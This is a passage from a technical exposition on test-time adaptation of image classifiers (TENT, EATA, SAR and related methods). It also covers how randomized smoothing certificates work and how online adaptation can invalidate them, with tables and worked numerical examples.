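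By then the damage has largely happened. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, looked for earlier signs in the network's features, the numbers that its last layer receives. They averaged the features over a batch, had the last layer classify this average, and measured

$$I = \ln C - H(p'),$$

where $p'$ is the resulting prediction. They call $I$ inequity. If the batch contains a fair mix of classes, the average should look like no class in particular, so $H(p')$ should be close to $\ln C$ and $I$ close to zero. They also measured redundancy, the extent to which different features carry correlated information.

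In the run that collapsed, inequity grew at an accelerating rate early in adaptation, while redundancy stayed stable as accuracy improved and then rose sharply. In the successful run at severity 3, both remained within a stable range. Inequity therefore seems the more useful early warning, but it can give false alarms because a batch that really consists mostly of one class will also raise it.

Errors can also build up over a long stream even when no single batch is bad. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, ran TENT through one ImageNet-C corruption after another without restoring the original parameters. After the first three corruption types, accuracy had fallen towards 0% on both corrupted and clean images. An operator can watch for this by comparing the adapted and original models' predictions on a small set of unlabelled images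 from the original conditions. If they disagree on more and more of the images, the adapted model is losing what it learned in training.

### Online adaptation and resets

TENT normally works online, carrying its updated parameters from one batch to the next. Episodic adaptation instead restores the original parameters after each image or batch, so errors cannot accumulate. Many benchmark experiments reset the model only when the corruption type changes. This is easy in an experiment, where the experimenter knows when the change happens, but harder in a deployed system such as a roadside camera.

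The 2022 experiments covered all three schedules, and also tested EATA, a modified version of TENT. Averaging the errors that Niu and colleagues report for each corruption gives these accuracies for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity:

| Method | Parameters reset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | not applicable | 18.0% |
| BN adaptation | not applicable | 33.5% |
| TENT | after each batch | 30.6% |
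| TENT | after each corruption type | 42.6% |
| EATA | after each corruption type | 47.8% |
| EATA | never | 48.0% |

TENT did worse than BN adaptation alone when it was reset after each batch. Its whole advantage in this experiment came from accumulating small updates over many batches, which also lets errors build up.

Episodic methods can perform better if they use more computation on each image. MEMO makes many altered copies of one image, adapts the network to give them consistent and confident predictions, and then resets the network. In the 2023 experiments by Niu and colleagues, MEMO improved the accuracy of every network they tried, but it took 55,980 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 110 seconds for TENT.

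### Filters, penalties and recovery

EATA changes which images contribute to the update and how far the parameters can move. Niu and colleagues found that adapting on high-entropy images could lower accuracy, presumably because the leading class is unreliable for those images. EATA therefore ignores every image whose entropy is above $E_0 = 0.4\ln C$ and weights the others by $e^{E_0-H}$. For ten classes the threshold is 0.92 nats, so the example prediction, with an entropy of 0.80, would be kept and given a weight of about 1.13.

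A second filter removes redundant images. EATA keeps a running average of the probability vectors from earlier updates and skips an image if the cosine similarity between its vector and this average is too high. On ImageNet images with the most severe Gaussian noise, the entropy filter raised accuracy from 28.4% to 34.3% and cut the number of images used to compute gradients from 50,000 to 26,694. Adding the redundancy filter cut that number to 19,121 but raised accuracy only to 35.0%, so its main benefit was saving computation.

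To limit forgetting, EATA adds the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{0})^2$$

to the entropy loss. Here $\theta_i$ is a current scale or shift parameter, $\theta_i^0$ is its original value, and $\omega_i$ measures how much the original predictions depend on it. To compute $\omega_i$, EATA runs the original network on about 2,000 unlabelled images from the original conditions, treats the predicted classes as labels and averages the squared derivatives of the training loss. With this penalty, accuracy on clean images stayed close to its original level even when the model was never reset.

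Neither filter removes confident errors. A wrong prediction with low entropy passes the entropy filter and receives a larger weight than an uncertain one.

Niu and colleagues proposed SAR in 2023 to address the large gradients they had seen before collapse. It keeps EATA's entropy threshold but replaces the ordinary gradient step with a sharpness-aware one. SAR moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the parameters as they were before the move. This favours flat regions, where a bad update changes the entropy only a little. SAR also tracks a running average of the entropy and restores the original parameters if the average becomes small enough to suggest collapse.

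They added these parts one at a time on a vision transformer, using the most severe corruptions and images sorted by class. Plain entropy minimisation reached 47.6% accuracy. Adding the entropy filter raised this to 53.1%, then the sharpness-aware step raised it to 54.5% and the reset to 58.2%. The last gain came entirely from two corruptions on which the model had still collapsed, with accuracy rising from 19.7% to 49.1% on snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% on frost.

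The 2025 extension, SAR², adds penalties for redundancy and inequity to the loss. Since a small batch may contain few classes, SAR² keeps a running average of the features for each predicted class and uses these averages to compute both measures. Niu and colleagues report that SAR triggered its reset three times across all their experiments, while SAR² never did. For a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, SAR² improved on SAR's accuracy by 21.9% in continuous adaptation with an uneven class mix.

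### Changing the loss

Another repair concerns the entropy loss itself. In *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021) pointed out that confident predictions, which should be the most trustworthy, contribute almost nothing to the loss's gradient. With two classes, the gradient is largest when the leading class has a probability of about 0.82, and it shrinks above that. Late in adaptation, most predictions are more confident than this, so the less certain images dominate the update.

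Their hard likelihood-ratio loss uses the odds of the leading class $c$ against all the others,

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\ln\frac{p_c}{\sum_{j\ne c}p_j},$$

and its derivative with respect to the leading logit is always −1. A soft version averages the same expression over all classes, weighted by their probabilities, and so gives less weight to uncertain predictions. For two classes, the upward push on the leading logit compares as follows:

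| Probability of leading class | Entropy | Hard likelihood ratio | Soft likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.82 | 0.22 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 1 | 1.01 |

With these losses, the network keeps learning from confident predictions, including wrong ones, and the losses have no lower bound at which the updates would stop. Mummadi and colleagues therefore add a diversity term, which penalises the difference between a running average of the predicted class probabilities and the class mix that the operator expects. A network that assigns every image to one class then incurs a large penalty. The weakness is that someone must supply the expected mix. If the method assumes equal proportions but most of the images show cars, the term pushes some correct predictions towards other classes.

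### When adaptation helps, harms or does nothing

The 2026 study by Guha Majumdar and Saha has the most detailed recent comparison of TENT and EATA on CIFAR-10-C. For each corruption and severity, they started both methods from a fresh copy of the same network and gave them the same 10,000 images in the same order. Both methods took one gradient step per batch of 200 images, so each made at most 50 updates per condition.

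The gradient updates helped most where the unadapted network was weakest. TENT reached 90.9% accuracy at the lowest severity, half a point above BN adaptation, and 81.4% at the highest, 1.9 points above. In the hardest condition, the most severe impulse noise, accuracy was 27.1% without adaptation, 63.7% with BN adaptation and 67.0% with TENT, so most of the recovery came from the new statistics.

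The study concludes that the adaptation methods cannot be ranked with confidence because their confidence intervals overlap. This is probably too cautious for TENT against BN adaptation. The intervals are wide mainly because the gains vary widely between conditions, and both methods were tested under the same conditions. A direct test of the difference between the two methods within each condition would be more sensitive, but the study only tests each method against the unadapted model.

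TENT lowered accuracy in six of the seven mild conditions that BN adaptation had harmed, all except the second level of fog. Its losses were consistently larger than those of BN adaptation. On the mildest brightness change, for example, TENT lost 1.14 points and BN adaptation lost 0.79. Unlike BN adaptation, TENT did not always improve with larger batches.

EATA performed almost the same as BN adaptation, with an average difference of 0.09 percentage points, while TENT and EATA differed by 1.08. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that filtering out unreliable images restricted EATA's update. A simpler possible explanation is that they used a similarity threshold of 0.05 and a penalty weight of 2,000, which the 2022 EATA paper gives for ImageNet, instead of the 0.4 and 1 it gives for CIFAR-10.

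The threshold matters because cosine similarity depends on the number of classes. If earlier predictions were spread evenly over $C$ classes, the similarity between their average and any new prediction is at least $1/\sqrt{C}$. This minimum is 0.03 for a thousand classes and 0.32 for ten, so with a threshold of 0.05, EATA would reject almost every CIFAR-10 image after the first batch. When Niu and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 settings in 2022, EATA adapted on 8,153 of every 10,000 images and had a lower error than TENT, 19.7% against 20.2%. The 2026 result is therefore better evidence of the effect of copying settings between datasets than of how well EATA performs.

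The study also checked for accumulated errors by running each method without resets through 256 batches that cycled through six corruptions at the highest severity. No method collapsed. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, TENT's accuracy on it was 76.4%, up from 74.4% before.

The CIFAR-10-C result is consistent with the collapse on ImageNet-C, where the test involved about nine times as many updates. Three corruption types with 50,000 images each, in batches of 64, make more than 2,300 updates. The ImageNet-C task was also much harder, with a thousand classes and far lower accuracy at the start. The CIFAR-10-C result is somewhat reassuring for a short deployment, but not for one that lasts months.

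### Over-certainty

Even when adaptation improves accuracy, it can make the predicted probabilities less reliable. Suppose a well-calibrated network gives its leading class a probability of 0.70 on each of 100 images and is right on 70 of them. If an update raises each probability to 0.79, as in the worked example, without changing any predicted class, the network is still right on 70 images, but its probabilities now overstate its accuracy by nine percentage points. Nado and colleagues found that recomputing the BN statistics reduced overconfidence under corruption, but minimising entropy as well can bring that overconfidence back.

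Amin and Kim (2025), in *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, argue that overconfidence is a general side effect of methods that aim to reduce entropy, and that it is dangerous under distribution shift because it encourages misplaced trust. Their method adapts the model using its own predictions as targets, but adjusts the confidence of those targets based on the original network's entropy and the size of its logits. They report better calibration than earlier methods at about the same accuracy.

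*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), an extension of EATA, had already addressed the problem by training on a consistency loss, which takes two forward passes per image. On the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, a vision transformer adapted with this loss alone reached 65.6% accuracy, with an average gap of 3.3 points between confidence and accuracy. The complete method, which also selects images and penalises forgetting as EATA does, reached 65.9% with the same gap.

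A smoothing certificate counts only the leading class on each noisy copy of the input, so overconfidence does not by itself inflate the certificate. For example, raising the leading class's probability from 0.70 to 0.79 on every copy would leave the certified radius unchanged.

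## The smoothing certificate and how adaptation invalidates it

For a base classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier $g$ is defined by

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}(f(x+\varepsilon)=c), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value in the image. The certificate for $g$ comes from a vote count and a theorem. Both require that $f$ not change in certain ways, but test-time adaptation can make those changes.

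### Counting votes

Cohen and colleagues certify an image $x$ in four steps:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of $x$ and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Run $f$ on $n = 100{,}000$ new noisy copies and count the votes for the guessed class.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound $\underline{p}$ on the true probability of that class. The bound may exceed the true probability with a chance of at most $\alpha = 0.001$.
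4. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, return the class and the certified radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise abstain.

$\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.841)=1$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)=2$.

The procedure uses separate copies for the guess and the count. Chance has usually helped the class that wins a vote, so estimating its probability from the same votes would tend to give too high a figure. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm because the procedure abstains unless the bound is above one half, which rarely happens for a class without a true majority.

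The theorem also has a more general form. If $\underline{p_A}$ is a lower bound for the leading class and $\overline{p_B}$ an upper bound for every other class, the radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\big).$$

Cohen and colleagues set $\overline{p_B} = 1-\underline{p_A}$, which gives the formula in step 4. They found that this bound is fairly tight, because the votes the leading class does not get typically go to a single runner-up.

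Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, defines it for $k$ votes as the smallest $p$ at which a count of $k$ or more would still have a probability above $\alpha$. If all $n$ votes agree, that probability is $p^n$, so the bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, or about 0.99993 with the usual settings. $\Phi^{-1}$ of this is 3.81, and with $\sigma = 0.25$ the radius is 0.95. Other counts give the following radii at the same noise level:

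| Votes for the class, out of 100,000 | Lower bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 0.75 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 0.57 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.32 |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.06 |
| 50,300 | 0.498 | abstains |

A radius of 1 would require about 218,000 unanimous votes. Voráček points out that the bound is lower than necessary when the votes are nearly unanimous. If the true probability is above $\alpha^{1/n}$, the bound can never exceed the true probability, so the chance of error is zero instead of the permitted 0.1%. He proposes a randomised bound whose chance of error is exactly 0.1%, which gives somewhat larger radii.

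The value of $\alpha$ applies to each image separately, so we would expect up to ten false certificates over 10,000 images. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects certified accuracy for this. With the correction, an apparent certified accuracy of 60% on 500 images means a true value of at least 59.2%, with 99% confidence. The operator must also fix $n$ in advance. If someone draws 100,000 copies, dislikes the result and draws more, the error rate of $\alpha$ is no longer guaranteed. Voráček describes an alternative, confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however long sampling continues.

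In 2019, certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics card. Prediction without a radius is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet image with 100 copies, though the procedure abstained on 12% of images. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change $g(x)$, but can push the vote close enough to even that the faster procedure abstains.

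### Why the radius holds

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Suppose $f$ returns A on noisy copies of $x$ with probability $p > 1/2$. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, so the noisy copies scatter around $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. The proof must bound how far the probability of A can fall, using no information about $f$ except $p$.

Let $q_0(z)$ and $q_\delta(z)$ be the probability densities of a noisy copy $z$ before and after the attack. Their ratio is

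$$\frac{q_\delta(z)}{q_0(z)} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta^{T}z}{\sigma^2} + b\Big),$$

where $b$ does not depend on $z$. The ratio grows as $z$ moves in the direction of $\delta$ and stays the same in every perpendicular direction. The function that suffers most from the attack returns A only where this ratio is small, because those points contribute most to $p$ for the weight they keep after the attack. Its boundary is therefore flat and perpendicular to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. Moving the centre of the noise towards this boundary by $\|\delta\|$ leaves A with a probability of

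$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big).$$

This is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.977$, the certified radius is 0.5. A perturbation of size 0.3 can lower the probability of A to 0.79 at worst, and only one of size 0.5 or more can lower it to one half. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified without further knowledge of $f$, because $f$ could be the worst-case function.

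It remains to confirm that no other function does worse. Let $h(z)$ be the probability that $f$ returns A when given $z$, let $S$ be the region in which the worst-case function returns A, and let $t$ be the density ratio on its boundary. Inside $S$, $q_\delta$ is at most $t\,q_0$, and outside it is at least $t\,q_0$. Hence

$$\int h\,q_\delta - \int_S q_\delta = \int_{S^c} h\,q_\delta - \int_S (1-h)\,q_\delta \ \ge\ t\Big[\int_{S^c} h\,q_0 - \int_S (1-h)\,q_0\Big] = t\Big[\int h\,q_0 - \int_S q_0\Big].$$

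The last bracket is nonnegative because $f$ returns A on the copies of $x$ at least as often as the worst-case function does. The left-hand side is therefore also nonnegative, so $f$ returns A at least as often as the worst-case function after the attack too.

The argument assumes little about $f$, and $h(z)$ can take any value from 0 to 1, but the argument uses the same $h$ with both $q_0$ and $q_\delta$. If the attack or anything else replaces $h$ with another function in the meantime, the inequality no longer relates the two sides.

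### A random classifier is allowed, a changing one is not

Sun, Mehra and colleagues treated this requirement as determinism. *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* (2022), the conference version of their study, states that the theorem "requires the base classifier M to be deterministic" and that they therefore cannot apply BN adaptation or TENT online. They adapted the model once and then kept it fixed.

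Their practical conclusion is right, but the theorem is less strict than they suggest. Cohen and colleagues state it for "any deterministic or random function", so a network that switches off random units on each run can serve as the base classifier, provided it draws those units afresh from the same distribution every time.

A classifier of single numbers illustrates this. Suppose that $f$ returns 1 if its input exceeds a threshold $m$ and 0 otherwise, and draws a new $m$ from a standard normal distribution at every call. With $\sigma = 1$ and $x = 1$, the probability of a vote for 1 is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.76, and the certified radius is 0.71. The smoothed classifier returns 1 for every positive $x$, so the true distance to a different prediction is 1. The extra randomness makes the certified radius smaller, but the certificate is still valid.

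If all 100,000 votes shared one draw of $m$, the confidence bound would no longer hold, because it assumes the votes are independent. At $x = -1$, the smoothed classifier returns 0, since a vote for 1 has a probability of only 0.24 when $m$ is drawn anew for each vote. But a single shared $m$ falls below −1 in about 16% of cases, and then most of the votes are for 1. The procedure would therefore return the wrong class in roughly 16% of runs, while the permitted error rate is 0.1%.

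Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, repeat the theorem for a deterministic or random classifier and add the missing condition that its output must not depend on previous inputs and outputs. Their counterexample is a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on.

With the standard settings, each certification takes 100,100 calls. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the first nine images all receive class 0 with the maximum radius of 0.95. The switch happens during the tenth, which still gets 99,000 votes for class 0 and a radius of 0.57. Every later image receives class 1, again with a radius of 0.95. If the operator now resubmits the first image unchanged, it receives class 1 despite its earlier certificate, and no step of the procedure would have revealed the problem.

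A valid certificate depends on two conditions. For any noisy copy $z$, the probability of each answer must be the same whether $z$ came from $x$ or from $x+\delta$. The votes must also be independent draws from that same function. Descriptions of smoothing often mention only the noise. For example, *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, describes the noisy copies as independent and identically distributed draws around $x$. That is enough when $f$ is fixed, because independent copies then produce independent votes, but not when the answer to one copy depends on the other copies in its batch.

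Neither condition limits how complicated $f$ may be, but $f$ must stay the same while its input changes. For example, AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) describes a base function that includes a classifier's entire training procedure.

Voráček and Hein mainly study another way the certificate can fail, even without adaptation. Its proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. They built a one-line classifier that detects traces of rounding in its input. At a pixel value of 210/255, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26, although the smoothed classifier gave a different answer at 0, which is 0.82 away. Their remedy, which samples the noise in discrete steps, hardly changed the results for ordinary networks. With $\sigma = 0.25$, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on 500 CIFAR-10 images was 60.0%, compared with 60.2%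 for the standard procedure. Rounding therefore seems to matter mainly when someone designs a classifier to exploit it, whereas adaptation can invalidate the certificate without any such intent because it changes the classifier.

### Later images move the statistics

The simplest model of an adapted network is a BN layer that subtracts a mean $\mu$, followed by a classifier that checks the sign:

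$$f(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } x > \mu, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a noisy copy of $x$ is classified as 1 with probability $\Phi(x-\mu)$. If $x$ lies above $\mu$, the smoothed classifier returns 1 and the certified radius is $x-\mu$, ignoring the small deduction for a finite number of votes. This radius equals the true distance to the threshold, which Cohen and colleagues proved holds for any two-class linear classifier. Any discrepancy in the following examples must therefore come from changes in $\mu$.

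Let $x = 1$ and $\mu = 0$. The procedure returns class 1 with a radius of 1. The model continues to adapt, and later images move $\mu$ to 0.8. If an attacker now adds a perturbation of −0.5 to $x$, half the certified radius, the input becomes 0.5. This is below the new threshold of 0.8, so the prediction changes to 0.

This can happen without anyone tampering with the data. Suppose the model keeps a running average $\mu$ that moves a tenth of the way towards the mean of each new batch, and the weather changes so that batches have a mean of 1 instead of 0. After 16 batches, $\mu$ has passed 0.8.

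The original certificate was correct for the classifier with $\mu = 0$, but that classifier is no longer in use. In this example, one could repair the certificate by subtracting the change in $\mu$ from the certified radius, which leaves 0.2. Deep networks have no such simple correction, because a small change to the statistics of an early layer passes through all the later ones. Without a proven limit on the effect of that change, the old radius is not guaranteed to hold for the new network.

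An operator could certify each image with the current model, freezing it until the count is finished. Each certificate would then apply to one version of the model, but benchmark averages would be hard to interpret. If TENT updates the model after every batch, the average certified radius (ACR) over the test set combines radii from many classifiers and does not measure the robustness of any one of them.

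Updating the network during the vote count causes a further problem. Suppose TENT runs on the noisy copies in batches of 200. It makes 500 updates while the procedure counts the votes for a single image, and each update makes the network more confident about that image. Later votes will tend to agree with earlier ones because the earlier copies have changed the parameters. The procedure may therefore count a majority that no fixed version of the network would have produced.

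### The noisy copies become the adaptation set

BN adaptation can break the certificate without any gradient updates. Certification code normally runs the network in evaluation mode, so its BN layers use stored statistics. Schneider and colleagues' implementation of BN adaptation needs those layers in training mode. When the two are combined, each batch consists entirely of noisy copies of one image, and every BN layer normalises by the statistics of those copies.

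In the one-number model, $\mu$ is then the mean of the copies, $x+\bar\varepsilon$, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average of the noise. Copy number $i$ gets the answer 1 if

$$x+\varepsilon_i > x+\bar\varepsilon, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \varepsilon_i > \bar\varepsilon .$$

The image has cancelled out. Whatever $x$ is, about half of the copies vote for 1, and the procedure abstains on nearly every image.

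The votes are not independent either. With two copies, exactly one always lies above their mean, so the first vote determines the second. With 100,000 copies, the correlation between any two votes is tiny, but there are so many pairs that it still narrows the spread of the count. The number of votes for 1 has a standard deviation of about 95, compared with 158 for independent votes. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes independent votes, so it no longer has the stated error rate.

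Abstaining on every image is a visible failure, but a slightly different classifier can fail without warning. Suppose that $f$ returns 1 if $x > \mu - 2$. With $\mu$ taken from the noisy copies, about 97.7% of them vote for 1, so every image gets class 1 with a certified radius of almost 2. With the stored mean of 0, the same network would classify an image at $x = -3$ as 0. The certificate is correct for a procedure that ignores its input, but it guarantees nothing about the classifier that the operator meant to certify.

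A real BN layer averages over all the positions in an image as well as over the copies, so it removes only what is common to all positions, such as a uniform change in brightness, and keeps the pattern within the image. The resulting network could still classify many images correctly. But it has effectively adapted to a single image, which Schneider and colleagues found could be much worse than not adapting, and thousands of noisy copies of that image do not make up for the lack of variety. However accurate the network is, its votes would still depend on one another unless the system reset the model and adapted it separately for each copy.

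### The attacked image helps to set the statistics

A certificate can also fail when the attacked image is part of the adaptation set. TENT, for instance, normalises each batch by its own mean and variance. A perturbation $\delta$ changes these statistics, so $x$ and $x+\delta$ go through different classifiers, even if both would have arrived at the same time and with the same other images in the batch.

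This does not always make an attack easier. Suppose $\mu$ is the average of $x = 1$ and one other image at −1, so $\mu = 0$. With $\mu$ held at 0, the certified radius is 1. A perturbation of −1.2 moves $x$ to −0.2, but it also moves $\mu$ to −0.6, so the prediction is still 1. Because the threshold moves with the image, the true distance to a different prediction is 2.

The effect can also go the other way. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the classifier returns 1 if $a > \mu$. The adaptation step sets $\mu$ to $b$, which might measure background brightness. For a clean image with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the threshold is 0, and the certified radius is 1 if the threshold stays fixed. An attacker lowers $a$ to 0.4 and raises $b$ to 0.6, a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.85, which is within the certified radius. But adaptation raises the threshold to 0.6,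 so the prediction changes to 0.

The same thing can happen in use, when the system certifies a received image that may already have been attacked. Because distance is symmetric, a valid certificate around the received image also covers the clean original, as long as the perturbation was smaller than the radius. Suppose the received image has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The adaptation step sets the threshold to 1, the prediction is 0, and the certified radius is 1. The clean original, 0.85 away, had $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, and the system would have classified it as 1. The certificate correctly establishes that the classifier with threshold 1 gives both images the same class, but the system uses that threshold only because it adapted to the attacked image.

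For a trained network, no one knows in advance whether including the image in its own adaptation set will help or hurt. The theorem can't be used to predict this, because it compares two inputs to the same function.

Images in a shared batch can also affect each other's predictions. Suppose a batch of four images has a mean $\mu$ of 0, with one image at 1 and another at 0.1. Raising the first by 0.9 moves $\mu$ to 0.225, which changes the prediction for the second from 1 to 0 even though the second image is unchanged. A certificate for the second image, computed with $\mu$ held at 0, would have a radius of 0.1 and still fail. Holding the statistics fixed throughout prevents all of these failures.

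### Guarantees that hold on average

The theorem requires only that the classifier be fixed. It involves no probability distribution over images, so distribution shift does not affect its validity. The only probabilities in it come from the added noise and the base classifier's own randomness, and the operator controls both.

Some newer methods give up this property to save computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the long vote count with a cheap test that they call a proxy certificate. It adds noise to the image once, runs the network, and approves the prediction if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Some approvals will be mistaken. The guarantee limits how often this happens:

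$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{the attack has changed the prediction and the test approves it}\big) \le \alpha .$$

Here $\alpha$ is usually 5%, and the probability is an average over future images. It does not apply to any one of them.

To choose $\lambda$, they collect between 200 and 500 unlabelled calibration images and run the full smoothing certificate on each. An image that passes cannot cause a mistaken approval, since no perturbation within the radius changes its prediction. They then add noise to each of the remaining images and choose the lowest $\lambda$ at which few enough of them are approved. The permitted share is smaller than $\alpha$, because an attacker may make approval more likely. For a radius $r$ it is

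$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big),$$

the same expression as in the proof of the smoothing theorem. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.14$, it comes to 2.7%. The rule also adds one imaginary failure to the count, so with 500 calibration images, at most 12 uncertified ones may pass. At $r = 0.75$ the permitted share is below 0.1%, and the imaginary failure alone would exceed it unless there were about 1,200 calibration images. This is presumably why the basic method has no results at that radius.

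The proxy takes much less computation than full smoothing. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.1% of the images, using 1,950 runs of a ResNet-50 for each certificate. The proxy certified 56.1% with a single run, plus 50 runs to determine the predicted class. Mistaken approvals were limited to 2.3%.

But this guarantee holds only if the calibration images and the clean versions of the future images are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally probable. Only the attacker's perturbations are exempt from this requirement. A threshold calibrated on clear days therefore carries no guarantee in fog, even if the network has not changed. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to such shifts. They suggest recalibrating on a few recent unlabelled images and leave the general problem of shift to future work.

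The guarantee limits the error rate to 5% only on average over classes and possible calibration sets, so even without a shift, the rate may exceed 5% for a particular class or calibration set. With a vision transformer and a radius of 0, the measured rate was 5.8%.

Recalibration and adaptation both use recent unlabelled images, but they are hard to combine. Zargarbashi and colleagues keep the network frozen and adjust only $\lambda$. If the network adapts afterwards, its confidence values change and the old threshold no longer fits. They also require calibration images that the network has not seen in training, because a network responds differently to images it was trained on. The same reasoning applies to images used for adaptation, so an operator who wanted both would need two separate sets of recent images, and would have to adapt the network first, hold it fixed, and only then calibrate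 the test.

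## Adapting once, then freezing and certifying: the test on corrupted images

The simplest way to combine adaptation with a valid certificate is to finish adapting before certification starts. With the roadside camera in fog, the operator would proceed as follows:

1. Collect an adaptation set, such as the first 500 images after the fog sets in, and exclude those images from certification.
2. Adapt the network to them, either by re-estimating the BN statistics or by running TENT for a set number of updates.
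3. Store the resulting statistics and parameters, and switch the BN layers to evaluation mode so that later inputs cannot change them.
4. Certify each later image with this frozen adapted model.
5. When conditions change, adapt again on new images and treat the result as a new classifier, whose predictions need new certificates.

TENT usually normalises each batch by that batch's own statistics, so in step 3 the operator has to compute and store final statistics, for instance from all the adaptation data after the last update.

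### What the certificate covers

Let $A$ be the adaptation set, $f_A$ the network adapted to it, and $g_A$ the smoothed classifier built on $f_A$. Once $A$ is fixed, $f_A$ is an ordinary classifier, and the smoothing theorem applies to it as to any other:

$$g_A(x+\delta) = g_A(x) \quad\text{for all } \|\delta\| < R_A(x).$$

An attacker who changes $x$ to $x+\delta$ does not change $A$, so both inputs go through the same network. The theorem does not depend on the quality of $A$. If the operator had adapted to images from sunny days by mistake, the certificates would still be valid, though the predictions would probably be worse and the radii smaller.

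Changing the adaptation images can alter $f_A$ itself, so the certificate does not cover such changes. Step 1 therefore excludes these images from certification.

The choice of $A$ must not depend on the image to be certified in any other way. If the operator adapts ten copies of the network to ten different sets and, for each image, reports the result from the copy with the largest radius, a perturbed version of the image could lead to a different choice of copy and so to a different prediction. This can happen even though each certificate is valid for its own copy. Certifying each image ten times also gives ten chances to overestimate a probability, which could raise the error rate from 0.1% to as much as 1%. Comparing the ten copies on separate images and then committing to one avoids both problems.

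Adaptation adds almost no computation. Re-estimating BN statistics takes roughly one run of the network per adaptation image, so adapting on 500 images takes about half a percent of the 100,100 runs needed for a single certificate.

### How far certified radii fall on corrupted images

Sun and colleagues tested this procedure in the study that introduced mACR. They first measured how much corruption reduces certified robustness without adaptation. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-110 on images with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ and used the same noise for certification. They certified 500 images at each severity of each corruption type, or 37,500 per model. They did the same for CIFAR-100, and for ImageNet with a ResNet-50, $\sigma = 0.5$ and 350 images per condition. The last three columns of the table group the corruptions by spatial frequency.

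| Dataset | Clean ACR | mACR under corruption | Low frequency | Middle frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.435 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.182 | 0.208 |
| ImageNet | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.155 | 0.228 | 0.385 |

The ImageNet radii are not directly comparable with the others because the noise was stronger, but the relative losses are. Corruption reduced the average certified radius (ACR) by 21% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 57% on ImageNet. Fog and low contrast did by far the most damage. They lowered the ACR to 0.187 and 0.137 respectively on CIFAR-10-C, and to 0.013 and 0.027 on ImageNet-C, where almost no guarantee remained.

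Better training for clean images raised these figures, but the ACR remained low under fog and low contrast. With MACER, which trains the network directly for larger certified radii, the clean ACR on CIFAR-10 was 0.539 and the mACR was 0.426, but the ACR was 0.232 under fog and 0.185 under low contrast.

*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) repeated the CIFAR-10-C measurement for a noise-trained network, with 100 images per condition, and obtained similar values, with an mACR of 0.343 and ACRs of 0.197 in fog and 0.146 at low contrast. It also reports that the smoothed classifier got 76.6% of images right when they were clean, 52.4% in fog and 39.4% at low contrast. Dividing the ACR by this share gives the average radius of the correct predictions alone, which was about 0.55 on clean images and between 0.37 and 0.38 in fog and at low contrast.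 The ACR therefore fell under these two corruptions both because the classifier made more errors and because its correct predictions had weaker guarantees on average.

### Why fog and low contrast do the most damage

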